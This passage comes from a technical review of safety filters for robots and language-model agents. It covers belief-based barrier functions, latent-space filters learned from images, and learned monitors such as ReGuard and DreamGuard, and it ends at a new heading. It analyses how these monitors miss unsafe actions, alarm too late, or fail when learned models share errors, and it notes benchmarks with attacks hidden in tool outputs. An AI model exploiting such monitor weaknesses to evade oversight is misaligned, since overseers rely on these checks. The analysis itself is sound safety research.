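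In the third simulation, the uncertainty does depend on the route. A car that can't measure its heading starts near a beacon and drives away from it, with an obstacle of radius 0.5 m in its way. The belief-based allowance ranges from about 0.3 m near the beacon to 1.2 m far from it. Over 2,000 runs per filter, the car collided in 61.3% of runs with the ordinary filter, 1.2% with the belief barrier, and none with the value function over beliefs. A constant margin of 1.47 m also prevented every collision, but it intervened immediately and was active 49% of the time. The belief-based filter was active 29% of the time and needed 36% less steering correction. A constant margin of 0.67 m, matched to the uncertainty at the obstacle, needed even less correction, and the car collided in only three runs.

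The belief-based filter is clearly better than a margin sized for the worst case, but only slightly better than one that happens to suit the danger's location. Its advantage should grow when the system meets obstacles in many places with different uncertainty, but the paper has no such experiment. The estimator also had the correct models of motion and noise in all three simulations. When the pursuit game was simple enough to solve on a grid, the neural network misclassified 4 to 8.5% of the unsafe set as safe.

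### One moment and a whole run

A 98.9% chance of safety at each moment is a pointwise guarantee. A whole journey calls for a horizon guarantee, which bounds the chance of any failure between start and finish. Adding up the risks of 100 moments, at 1.11% each, gives a bound of 111%, which is useless because no probability exceeds 100%. If the errors at those moments were independent, the chance of at least one failure could be as high as 67%. Errors a fraction of a second apart are usually similar, so the real figure should be lower, but the theorem doesn't establish how much lower. The quadrotor at κ = 2 collided in 1.55% of whole runs, although the theorem allows a risk of 13.5% at every moment. Paudel and Borquez leave a horizon guarantee to future work.

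Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, get a bound from conformal prediction, which uses earlier samples to bound a new value without knowing their distribution. If 99 samples and one new value are drawn independently from the same source, the new value is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 1% probability of being the largest. The largest of the 99 samples is therefore an upper bound that holds with 99% probability. In general, with k samples in ascending order, the one in position (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, is an upper bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

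The belief is a cloud of particles, each a complete guess at the state, so it need not be Gaussian. Between two measurements, the filter moves each particle according to the motion model, with its own random disturbance, and records its closest approach to failure. If the true state is another draw from the same distribution, conformal prediction applies to its closest approach too. With 8,000 particles and a permitted risk of 1%, the filter must find a single action that keeps 7,921 particles safe, and may ignore the 79 in most danger. Such an action may not exist. Because the filter records the closest approach over the whole interval, the guarantee covers every instant between the two measurements.

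Over M intervals the guaranteed probability is

(1 − δ)^M

A ten-second run with five measurements a second has 50 intervals, so a 1% risk per interval guarantees only a 61% probability of staying safe throughout. In one task Vahs and colleagues had to accept a 10% risk per interval because the robot would otherwise not move, which lowers the guarantee over 50 intervals to 0.5%. Guaranteeing 99% would require a risk of 0.02% per interval, and with 8,000 particles the filter could then no longer ignore any of them. The robots did much better than these bounds, but although the guarantee formally covers the whole run, it is too weak at the settings tested to be of much practical use.

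It also assumes that a measurement never turns a safe belief into an unsafe one. Vahs and colleagues put the probability of such a jump at up to 9% in their 2023 example. In the 2026 paper, they report that they never observed one in their simulations and experiments.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*, calculate how much a robot's belief can jump when a measurement arrives without breaking the filter's risk limit. The robot moves among an unknown and changing number of objects, and its belief gives the expected number in any region. If the expected number dangerously close to the robot is Λ, the chance that there are none is e^(−Λ) in their model. A risk limit of 5% therefore allows Λ to reach 0.051. Between measurements the filter enforces a stricter limit of 1%, which keeps Λ below 0.010, so a measurement can add 0.041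 to Λ without breaking the 5% limit.

That is enough for ordinary noise. But an object that comes into view from behind a corner and is already too close adds about 1 to Λ, far more than the filter can absorb. Han and colleagues acknowledge that control can't generally make up for this. The method works well for objects already in view. In 100 simulated runs, a robot had to keep four moving objects in its field of view. With the 1% setting it never lost one, whereas two filters that reduced the belief to a single position per object failed in 31 and 49 runs.

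### Moving in order to find out more

A robot that grows more cautious with uncertainty can stay safe but fail to reach its goal. In one simulation by Vahs and colleagues, a robot starts somewhere between −10 and 10 on a line and must stop within 1 of the origin without entering the forbidden region, which begins at 10. Its sensor is most accurate next to that region. A controller that steered the estimated position towards the goal, combined with a safety filter, avoided the forbidden region in all 100 runs but reached the goal in only 51. In a two-dimensional version, where the robot measures its distance to an antenna, the same combination succeeded in 5 of 100 runs.

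The robot has to get better readings, even if that means moving away from the goal at first. Vahs and colleagues add a separate controller for this. It takes the command from the controller that steers the estimate towards the goal and changes it as little as possible while reducing uncertainty. The safety filter then changes the result only as much as needed for safety. They measure uncertainty by the radius of the circle around the estimate that contains the true state with 99% probability, again computed by conformal prediction. Entropy, the more usual measure, doesn't work here because it is the same for equally weighted particles whether they are close together or far apart.

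The information-gathering controller relies on a belief control Lyapunov function, a function W of the belief that is positive while the robot is too uncertain and zero or below once it isn't. A barrier function limits how fast safety may decrease, whereas here the controller has to make W decrease by choosing an action for which the expected next value is at most a fixed fraction of the present one. If the controller can always find such an action, the robot eventually finds out where it is.

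Such a function is hard to write down for thousands of particles, so Vahs and colleagues learn it by reinforcement learning. The learner pays a cost of at least 1 at every step until the robot has located itself, and W is the expected total cost under the best policy, with each later step discounted by a factor of 0.99. It follows that

W(now) = cost now + 0.99 × expected W(next)

and therefore

expected W(next) = (W(now) − cost now)/0.99

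Since the cost is at least 1, the right-hand side is smaller than W(now) whenever W(now) is below 100, so the best policy makes W decrease. This holds for the exact W, which a trained network only approximates. In a version with just two particles, where the required decrease could be checked, it held for 98% of sampled beliefs outside the goal, and the robot located itself in every run.

With all three controllers, the robot succeeded in 99% of runs on the line and 95% in the antenna task. The best of the planners that search over future actions and observations succeeded in 56% and 0%. Without the safety filter, the information-gathering robot nearly always reached the goal but entered the forbidden region in 97% of runs on the line and 59% in the antenna task. It needs the filter most while gathering information, since the good readings may be in dangerous places.

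The controllers can also conflict. In a task where the robot can locate itself only by bumping into walls, one bump left it with several separate clusters of possible positions. The goal controller's commands would have taken many of the particles through the forbidden region, so the filter blocked them, and the robot stood still until time ran out. Vahs and colleagues fixed this by monitoring W and switching to the action that lowers it fastest if the robot gains no information for more than a second. That worked in the case they show, but they don't prove that it always will.

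They also tested the system on a model spacecraft that floats on air bearings, in a scenario where the cameras have failed and the craft can detect only its impacts with the walls. Motion capture with added noise supplied its velocity. To get through a narrow passage, the craft first bumped the top wall to find its vertical position. After passing through, it bumped another wall to find its horizontal position before docking. These demonstrations show the method working in real time with 8,000 particles, but they don't provide failure rates.

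*VISION-SLS*, by Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, combines safety and information gathering in a single plan. Like deterministic margins, it uses hard error bounds instead of probabilities. It chooses the route and the feedback controller together so that every state within the bounds satisfies the constraints. In a simulated car park with an obscured area, the planned route went around that area because the camera was less accurate there. The car broke a constraint in 1.6% of runs, compared with 6.5% for a planner that ignored uncertainty when choosing the route and 56% for one that sought information but kept no margin. In theory the figure should be zero, but the error bound came from calibration data and covered 99% of the tested states.

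### What the belief takes for granted

All of these methods need a model of how the system moves, which they use to update the belief over time, and a model of the sensor. The robot that bumps into walls can interpret a bump only because it has a map and the bump sensor's error rate, which is 1% in the simulation.

The probabilities are only as accurate as the covariance used to compute them. If the true standard deviation is one and a half times what the estimator reports, a filter set to κ = 3 allows for only two true standard deviations, and the guarantee falls from 0.989 to 0.865. If it is twice the reported value, the guarantee falls to 0.675. For nonlinear systems, a Gaussian belief is an approximation, as Vahs and colleagues acknowledged in 2023. Particles avoid the Gaussian assumption, but they are true samples of the belief only as their number approaches infinity. Han and colleagues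 leave the difference between the computed belief and the correct one to future work.

A constant sensor error is especially hard for this kind of filter to handle, because more readings reduce the reported uncertainty without reducing the error. Suppose the range sensor always reads a metre too long, but the estimator treats its errors as independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. If the car's motion is known exactly, 25 readings bring the reported standard deviation down to 0.1 m. At κ = 3 the filter then keeps a margin of 0.3 m, but the wall is still a metre closer than the estimate, so a fixed margin of 1 m would be safer.

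Finally, someone has to list the state variables in advance. Han and colleagues relax this a little by letting the number of objects change, but all the objects must be of one kind with known dynamics, and the robot must know its own state. For the car and the wall, a belief about distance and speed may be accurate but leave out ice on the road. If ice means the brakes can slow the car at only 2 m/s² instead of 5, the car needs 25 m to stop from 10 m/s, and a filter that starts braking 10 m from the wall acts too late. A designer who thinks of ice can add friction as another variable, but it is hard to say which variables to list for a robot arm that must not spill the contents of a bag.

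## Learning the state from camera images

For a bag of sweets, the state variables would have to include the position of every sweet and the stiffness of the bag, and someone would have to model how the bag and sweets move when a robot arm pulls on one corner. Cloth that may tear and food that may burn are no easier to model. Yet anyone can tell from a photograph that the sweets have spilled across the table. So one can train a neural network to summarise the robot's camera images, treat the summary as the state, and define failure by giving examples.

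*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a latent safety filter that keeps the classical reachability calculation but learns all of its inputs from data.

### How a latent safety filter works

The safety filter relies on a learned world model, a neural network trained on recordings of the robot's actions and camera images. An encoder computes a latent state from each new image and the latent state that the model had predicted for that moment. A transition model then predicts the next latent state for any action. A Kalman filter works in the same two steps, but an engineer supplies its models of the motion and the sensor. The world model is trained to produce latent states from which it can reconstruct the images, or predict how the encoder will represent the next one, but training doesn't specify what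 the numbers in a latent state should mean.

A classifier takes the place of l, the distance to failure. People label recorded images as safe or failed, and training pushes the classifier's output above zero for the safe ones and below zero for the others. The safety equation then has the same form as before, with the latent state z instead of the state s:

V(z) = min{ l(z), max over a of E[V(z′)] }

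Here z′ is the next latent state that the world model predicts for action a. E is the average over possible values of z′, because many world models predict several outcomes with different probabilities.

This can't be solved on a grid, because even for a simple simulated car the latent state has 544 numbers. Nakamura and colleagues use reinforcement learning. The learning algorithm tries actions inside the world model, gets the classifier's output for each predicted latent state, and learns both V and the fallback policy. In the car experiment, each imagined run starts from a real recorded image and stops after 25 steps, before the predictions drift too far from the data. The robot doesn't have to spill anything during this training, but the recordings must already include some spills, because the filter can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict.

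At run time, the filter encodes the current image and predicts the latent state that the proposed action would lead to. It allows the action only if V at that predicted state is above a small positive threshold.

### An implicit belief

A single image rarely shows the whole state. A photograph doesn't show how fast a car is moving or what is inside a bag. Many world models therefore use a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, so that the latent state depends on all past images and actions, as a belief does. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes how training makes the encoder approximate a probability distribution over latent states given that history.

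Some evidence suggests that recurrent networks learn something like a belief. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained such networks to estimate the value of actions and compared their hidden states with the belief. During training, the hidden states came to carry more information about the belief over variables that mattered for the task, and less about the others. Agents whose networks captured more of the belief also performed better.

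The networks kept the information their training objective required. A world model trained to reconstruct images has a different objective, so it may not keep the variable that matters for safety. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter can distinguish states only by the information the encoder keeps.

A latent state also has no error bound. The transition model outputs a variance, but Seo and colleagues found that it doesn't accurately reflect how random the outcomes are. The individual coordinates have no known meaning either. An engineer can add a margin for a range sensor that is off by up to 1 m, but nobody knows what an error of 0.4 in the 207th latent coordinate would mean for the sweets. Distances between latent states don't solve this problem because, as Seo and Bajcsy (2026) note in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for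 Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, a latent state very close to the predicted one may represent something physically impossible.

### A car, some blocks and a bag of Skittles

Nakamura and colleagues first tested their filter on a simulated car that has to steer around an obstacle at a constant 1 m/s, a problem simple enough to solve exactly on a grid. The filter received an image of the scene and the car's heading. It wrongly classed 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe, compared with 1.1% and 0.8% for a filter that used the same learning method but had the true state. From 250 starting points where a safe course existed, its fallback policy kept the car safe 240 times, compared with 246 with the true state. The filter therefore performed almost as well with images as with the true state. But since the speed never changes, the image and heading together give the car's full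 state, so this experiment didn't test how well the filter works with hidden variables.

In the second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as neither fell over. In one recorded failure, V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and they had fallen by step 28. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced failures from 36% to 20%, and the arm completed the task in the remaining 80%. An alternative filter, which estimated the risk of failure instead of solving the safety equation, reduced failures to 22%, but only at a setting that left the task unfinished in 70% of runs.

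The real arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. Its world model used only the last three camera frames, so it had almost no memory. The researchers recorded 1,000 runs of random movements, 150 clean lifts and 150 spills, and labelled the spills by hand. They then sealed a bag's opening and demonstrated lifts from the other end, to train a controller that would spill from an open one. With an open bag, this controller spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled them in four, and in three of those only one Skittle fell out. The filter didn't hinder a good controller, which spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with or without it.

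The same filter worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with bags of M&Ms, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised them as bags of sweets, but that the transition model still predicted that they would move like Skittles bags.

### When the model predicts safety that isn't there

The M&M example illustrates a general problem with world models. A world model predicts an outcome for every action, including actions unlike any in its training data, and it may wrongly predict that an unsafe action is safe. Seo and colleagues give an example in which a simulated car must avoid a rectangular region that no car enters in the training data. When they had the model predict what would happen if the car drove in, the car disappeared from the region and reappeared somewhere safe. A value function learned from such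 predictions treats driving into the region as harmless. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it searches for the actions with the highest predicted safety, so it tends to choose those whose safety the model most overestimates.

Their remedy is to treat the model's ignorance as another kind of failure. They train five or ten small networks, each starting from different random weights, to predict the next latent state. The networks tend to agree where there is plenty of data and disagree where there is little. The measure of disagreement is

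u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is an entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If the outcome is truly random, every network predicts a wide spread, and the subtraction largely cancels it. What remains is disagreement due to lack of data. A version that didn't separate the two left 28% of runs unfinished in a block-pulling task, compared with 8% for this one.

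The filter adds u to the latent state and replaces the classifier's output with

min{ l(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. This is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if u exceeds the threshold ε. The rest of the calculation is unchanged, so the filter steers away from situations that the model can't predict just as it steers away from spills, and it does so in advance.

Conformal prediction sets the threshold ε from recordings held back from training. In the simulations, a new run from the same source has at least a 95% chance of keeping 95% of its steps below ε. This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but not how often the filter misses an unfamiliar danger, because nobody has a representative sample of such dangers to calibrate with.

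| Test | No filter | Latent filter | With uncertainty added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car: unsafe states classed as safe | – | 30% | 5% |
| Car: kept safe from 181 difficult starts | – | 63% | 82% |
| Simulated block pulling, 1,000 starts: failed | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| Simulated block pulling, 1,000 starts: unfinished | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| Real Jenga tower, 50 replays: collapsed | 100% | 82% | 8% |

The Jenga result is the most striking, but the test didn't measure whether the robot could still finish its task. The researchers replayed 50 recorded sequences of actions that had brought the tower down, so the failure rate was 100% without a filter and would have been 0% with a filter that froze the robot. In the block-pulling test, which did measure task completion, the new filter had a third fewer failures than the old one and slightly more successes (72% against 68%), but it overrode the controller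 in 38% of steps instead of 7%.

The advantage also depends on the amount of training data. The car's training set consisted of 1,000 runs that never entered the unsafe set and only 50 random ones. When Seo and colleagues used 500 random runs instead, both filters classified 97% of states correctly (averaging the rates for safe and unsafe states).

### Errors that all the networks share

Networks trained on the same data can make similar predictions that are all wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery patch where the car moved one and a half times as fast. The networks' predictions differed no more inside the patch than outside, so the safety filter that relied on this disagreement to measure uncertainty didn't react to the change, and the car crashed.

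Cao and Bansal measure the model's error directly instead. At each step they compare the latent state the model predicted with the one the encoder infers from the new image. The filter sets a radius based on the recent gaps between the two and uses the lowest value of V within that radius of the next prediction. On the slippery patch the gap rose sharply, and the filter steered the car away in time. They also tested the filter on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the filters received images ten steps old, this one prevented twice as many failures as the best earlier filter.

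However, the filter becomes more cautious only after the model makes a visible error, which is too late if the first error is the accident. The radius is also a distance in latent space, so the region within it may include physically impossible states. Cao and Bansal cap the radius for that reason.

Seo and Bajcsy choose more carefully which errors to allow for. Their adversary may alter the model's prediction only by a limited amount, and may not choose latent states unlike those in the training data. Conformal prediction sets both limits. The filter then plans for the worst plausible outcome instead of the average one, which matters in cases such as when the same movement of a spatula sometimes slides an egg onto a plate and sometimes flips it. Failures fell from 11.4% to 3.8% with a simulated car whose steering randomly reversed, and from 44% to 13% with a real robot arm. Since the limits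 come from recorded data, this should help with variation that appears in the recordings, but not with conditions missing from them, such as a slippery patch.

### Changing the constraint at run time

The filters described so far have a fixed definition of failure, and changing it means training V again. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user supply a photograph of an outcome to avoid. The filter treats a latent state as a failure if it is too similar to the encoded photograph. Comparing raw latent states directly worked poorly, so the researchers trained another network to compare them, using images labelled with the objects' positions. In 30 replays, a real robot arm swept objects towards a forbidden area the user had chosen by photograph, and the objects were too close to it less than 2% of the time. The method works only for photographs like those in the world model's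 training data.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) describes an image-based filter that accepts instructions such as "avoid the milk box". In a simulated task where a robot arm had to carry a block past obstacles, the filter reduced collisions from 76% to 46% of runs, but task success also fell from 100% to 40%. The training labels came from the simulator because none of the eleven vision-language models tested could recognise failures reliably. The model with the highest overall accuracy missed 44% of failures.

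### What kind of assurance this gives

The classical theorem applies to the true state, whereas a latent safety filter uses latent states and learned predictions. Nakamura and colleagues explain that even a perfect solution of the latent equation would only guarantee that the robot does its best to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". In practice, errors in the world model, the classifier and V weaken even that guarantee. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, accordingly classifies latent filters as empirical safeguards without strict analytic guarantees.

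The guarantees from conformal prediction are valid, but each covers only one component of the filter. Cao and Bansal, for example, prove a limit on how often the model's error exceeds the radius. At the settings of their tomato experiment, the error exceeds the radius in at most 62% of the steps in a 100-step run, with 75% probability. This limit assumes that the run resembles the calibration data, which may not be true once the filter intervenes. Even an error within the radius doesn't ensure safety if V is wrong.

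The case for these filters therefore rests on tests, which support conclusions only about conditions like those tested. Four spills in 15 runs are compatible with a true spill rate between about 8% and 55%. That range applies only to the same controller and arm with similar bags of Skittles, and a stiffer bag made the filter fail.

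## Learning a safety monitor from a language-model agent's text

The language model in an agent already converts the text it receives into vectors of numbers. In October 2025, Pandya and Bland, with four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Princeton, proposed using those vectors as the latent state of a safety filter, much as latent filters for robots use encoded camera images.

Most guardrails for language models classify text and block whatever looks dangerous. Pandya and Bland see two faults in this approach. First, text can look harmless when its outcome isn't, as when an order for garden furniture empties the user's bank account. Second, blocking an action may not prevent harm, since a car heading for an obstacle will still hit it if the guardrail only withholds the next steering command. Their filter, ReGuard (short for "recovery guardrail"), therefore judges actions by their consequences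 and has a fallback policy.

### The agent and its world

The agent receives only a text observation o, never the true state s, such as the balance of an account. Its action a is a string of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. That string changes the world only through something that acts on it, such as a program that converts "steer left" into a steering angle, or a person who reads the advice and may ignore it. Pandya and Bland count such a person's risk tolerance as part of the state. This kind of model is called a partially observable Markov decision process.

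The latent state z encodes the recent history of observations and actions:

z(t) = E(o(t−H), …, o(t), a(t−H), …, a(t−1))

E is the encoder. H can be as long as the model's context window, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once. If no observation in that window reflects a fact, that fact can't affect z.

Failure depends on s, not on wording. For a shopping agent, l(s) is the budget minus the cost of the cart. For a car, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. The safety value is defined in the classical way, except that the policy must choose its actions based on z.

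### Training the monitor and the fallback together

ReGuard learns a function Q(z, a), which estimates how close the system will come to failure if the agent takes action a now and the fallback policy takes over afterwards. The monitor approves an action if Q is positive, and the fallback policy picks the action with the highest Q, so one network does both jobs. Training fits it to

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ)·l(s′) + γ·min{ l(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }

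where s′ and z′ are the next true state and the next latent state. With γ = 1 this would be the ordinary safety equation, written for actions. Pandya and Bland use γ = 0.99 because the calculation then converges to a single solution, but this makes Q slightly optimistic about distant failures. Suppose a car keeps 1 m of clearance for ten steps and then overlaps an obstacle by 0.1 m. Its value should be −0.1, but the discounted formula gives about +0.005.

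During training, the model chooses an action, and a simulator carries it out and returns l(s′) and the next piece of text. Nobody has to label the text as safe or unsafe. The network never receives the true state, which affects training only through l.

An action can be many tokens long, but the world changes only when the action is complete. Pandya and Bland therefore give every token before the end of the action the l of the present state, and set γ to 1 until the action ends. The discount of 0.99 applies once per step of the world, so a long action is discounted no more than a short one. In the driving and shopping experiments each action is a single token, a letter or a number, but when ReGuard gives advice, it can write up to 50 tokens. To keep the advice readable, ReGuard adds its safety score for each token, multiplied by 38, to the original language model's score for that token.

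ReGuard is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Training it to drive took 66 hours on one consumer graphics card, compared with one hour for a filter that received the true state. Once trained, ReGuard can check different agents in that environment without access to their weights.

### One latent state, several possible worlds

The agent acts on z, but l is a function of s, so defining the safe set requires a link between z and s. Pandya and Bland use a decoder D that maps each latent state to one world state. A latent state is safe if some policy can keep D(z) out of the failure set from then on. In a footnote, they acknowledge that one latent state can correspond to several world states because the agent is uncertain. D(z) would then be a set, and every state in it would have to avoid failure. They treat D(z) as a single state to keep the presentation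 simple.

The two versions can give different results for the same action. Suppose an agent may spend a user's money but must leave at least $500 in the account for bills. The bank's web page shows $900 but doesn't list pending payments, and a $300 card payment may be pending. The agent proposes to buy a $200 item that can't be returned.

| | No payment pending | $300 payment pending |
|---|---|---|
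| Final balance if the agent buys | $700 | $400 |
| Margin above $500 if it buys | +$200 | −$100 |
| Margin above $500 if it doesn't buy | +$400 | +$100 |

The agent has received the same text in both cases, so z is the same. If a payment is pending only 10% of the time, a decoder that returns the most likely state returns the one with no pending payment. The single-state filter then computes a margin of +$200 and approves the purchase. The set version uses the worse of the two margins, −$100, and rejects the purchase. Not buying is safe in both cases.

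The decoded state is really a state estimate under another name, used without any margin for error.

In practice, ReGuard has no decoder, because the simulator supplies l for the true state during training. This still doesn't produce the set version, because Q-learning, the training method, generally fits Q to the average of the outcomes that follow the same latent state and action. In the example the average is 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 100, or +$170, so this filter would also approve the purchase. It would keep approving it until the chance of a pending payment reached two thirds, because the $200 margin in one case outweighs the $100 shortfall in the other. At 60%, the purchase would probably break the limit, yet Q would still be +$20. A decoder that returned the most likely state would reject the purchase in that case.

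Pandya and Bland note that the set version corresponds to a well-studied worst-case value function, but someone still has to determine which states belong in the set. A distance sensor's error bound determines the set, but a web page has no such bound. Designers could build a simulator that pairs the same text with different hidden facts and train the monitor on the worst outcome, but this would cover only the facts they had thought to vary.

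### Driving from a written description

In the main experiment, a simulated car moved at a constant speed past two obstacles. Every half second, the model received a description of the scene and chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. In the first comparison, each policy steered the whole way, so none was shielding another agent.

| Policy | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the true state as input | 85.2% | 13.2% |
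| Text-based, trained to copy the choices of the true-state policy | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Text-based, trained on a language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no special training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard comes fairly close to the policy with the true state, but the text leaves out almost nothing about that state. The car's state is three numbers, two for position and one for heading. The description gives the distances to the goal and the road edges to the centimetre and the heading to a tenth of a degree. It also gives the speed and the distance and direction of each obstacle. The obstacles stay in the same places throughout. Apart from rounding, each description therefore fits only one state, so the single-state and set versions agree. The text-based policy that copied the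 true-state policy came within 3.3 percentage points of it, which suggests that most of ReGuard's shortfall comes from the difficulty of learning rather than from missing information.

The experiment shows that a small language model can learn a useful safety value from numbers written in prose. The comparison with untrained models is less informative now, because all the models date from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-5 ran with as little reasoning as its settings allow. Newer models are much better at problems like working out which way to steer from stated distances and angles.

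ReGuard's monitor caught only 56% of unsafe actions, meaning those after which ReGuard's own fallback policy went on to fail, even if a better driver could have avoided the crash. Its predictions of whether any policy could still avoid failure almost perfectly matched those of a monitor that had the true state (an F1 score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect). It also rejected only 1% of the actions from which the best policy could have recovered. According to Pandya and Bland, the monitor overestimates what its fallback policy can do. That is a serious fault in a safety filter, because the fallback policy has to take over. GPT-5, by contrast, caught 92% of the unsafe actions but rejected 94% of the actions from which the best policy could have recovered.

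Pandya and Bland then used ReGuard as a filter on three Llama models of different sizes, and it raised the success rate of each. They compared it with a monitor modelled on Llama Guard, a widely used text classifier, which they trained to predict whether the next step would be a failure. This monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation stopped whenever it raised an alarm. When they gave it a fallback policy instead, the success rate hardly improved, even with the policy that had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs on its own. The alarms came too late for the fallback policy to steer away, because the car travels 5 m per step with a turning radius of 12 m and so can move only about 1 m sideways in one step. This is good evidence that a monitor has to look more than one step ahead and warn early enough for the fallback policy to avoid the failure.

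When sensors already supply the car's position and the distances to obstacles, a filter doesn't have to read them from text. In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025), a language model plans a robot's route, but the filter receives the robot's measured state. The filter uses recorded motion data to calculate a region that contains every position the robot could reach under the plan. If the region touches an obstacle, the filter adjusts the plan, and if it can't find a safe adjustment in time, it reverts to an earlier safe plan. This approach has a formal guarantee, assuming the robot instantly senses every obstacle.

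### Shopping and advising a driver

In the shopping experiment, the agent has a cart of up to ten items and may remove at most five to bring the total under $50. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, the same as GPT-4o without special training. Three Llama models, also without special training, succeeded with four or five. With only eight carts, a difference of two or three could easily be due to chance.

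Here, too, the text contains everything the failure condition depends on. The page lists every price, the total, and the number of actions left. Removing the most expensive item each time is always the best strategy, and a few lines of ordinary code could follow it. The experiment defines l as the budget minus the cart total, so shipping and tax, which the page has a section for estimating, can't cause a failure, though they could push a real order over the budget.

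In the third experiment, the agent can only advise a driver, whom another language model simulates. One version of the driver has no particular personality, and the other follows advice only if it sounds urgent. These are the success rates:

| Advice | Ordinary driver | Driver who needs urgency |
|---|---|---|
| At every step, from the original Llama model | 82.4% | 42.9% |
| At every step, from ReGuard | 84.9% | 53.3% |
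| None | 44.9% | 26.4% |
| From ReGuard, only when its monitor objects | 64.2% | 41.6% |

ReGuard learned to adapt its advice to the driver. It suggested that the ordinary driver steer left to get closer to the goal, while for the other driver it stressed the danger of the obstacle and wrote the recommended action in capitals. However, its prompt already contained the correct steering choice, which the researchers had calculated from the true state. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether ReGuard can persuade a driver, and barely tests whether it can work out the situation from text. With the ordinary driver, 25.4% of runs failed when ReGuard gave advice only after its monitor flagged a problem, compared with 15.1% when it gave advice at every step. This difference would be consistent with the monitor missing some dangerous moments.

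### Where the true outcomes come from

ReGuard's training requires a simulator that returns the actual outcome of each action. Pandya and Bland call building one an open challenge for many kinds of agent. It is easy for a car moving on a flat plane or a cart with listed prices. An agent that handles someone's email would need a simulator in which a forwarded message can reach the wrong person, who then does something harmful with it. The simulator also has to include the facts hidden from the agent. If no simulated account ever has a pending payment, the monitor can't learn to allow for one.

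Engineered systems are more promising. *SiLR* (2026) describes a check for agents that operate infrastructure such as power grids. The check runs each proposed tool call in a simulator before deciding whether to allow it. It can allow a step that improves the system's state but still leaves it outside its limits, which helps when recovery takes several actions. Each simulation must start from the system's current state, so the method needs an accurate state estimate at every check. ReGuard, by contrast, needs its simulator only during training.

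Without a simulator, a monitor can be trained on labelled records. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) train one built around a recurrent world model. A language model suggested which recorded steps were hazardous, and two people reviewed the labels. On a benchmark of slowly building risks, the monitor intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 3.7% of safe ones. (These percentages match 26 of 27 and 1 of 27, so the test set was probably small.) False alarms rose to 29.4% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes attacks hidden in tool outputs. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds. The monitor can interrupt the agent but doesn't propose a safer action. Its labels are also limited to what the records contain. If a leaked file did harm after a recording ended or outside what it covered, the reviewers had no direct evidence of it.

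ReGuard and this monitor both learn a fixed definition of failure, while the robot filters of Tabbara and colleagues accept written instructions. Versions of those filters that received the objects' true positions completed more tasks than versions that used images, with similar or fewer collisions.

A language model can also predict the consequences of an agent's actions without special training, while the agent is running. *SafePred* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer and checks the predictions against a written safety policy. It worked well with strong commercial models, but open models without further training often flagged reasonable exploration as high-risk.

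In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with newer models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini-3.7-Flash. In digital office work, a guardrail that blocked actions with bad predicted consequences raised the safety scores of all four agents by 3 to 10 points out of 100, but it also used about six times as many tokens. In simulated household tasks, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for one agent and fell for the other three. Several models also missed many more risks when they had to predict beyond the next action.

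Some of the benefit had little to do with the predictions. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the explanations given to one agent with irrelevant text, its safety score rose by a further 3.5 points, but its task completion score fell by 10.5. Interrupting an agent can make it safer simply because it does less. The researchers also ran each proposed action in a copy of the environment, so that the guardrail had the real next outcome instead of a prediction. The safety score was 84.7, compared with 85.1 for ordinary predictions. Even knowing the real next outcome didn't prevent violations later in the task, much as the one-step monitor in the driving experiment raised its alarms too late.

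## Describing the agent's world by a few recorded facts

A monitor that reads an agent's text has to infer facts that a computer often already stores. The file system records whether the agent has permission to write to a folder, and the tool log records whether it has deleted anything. A safety filter could look up a few facts like these and ignore the rest of the world.

Ali Baheri and Peng Wei (2026) build such a filter in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*. They calculate an upper limit on the chance that an agent does irreversible harm at any point in a task. Belief-based filters for robots provide only a very weak form of this horizon guarantee. The limit holds for any language model used with the filter, so a company can replace the model without recalculating the limit.

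### From a transcript to a short list

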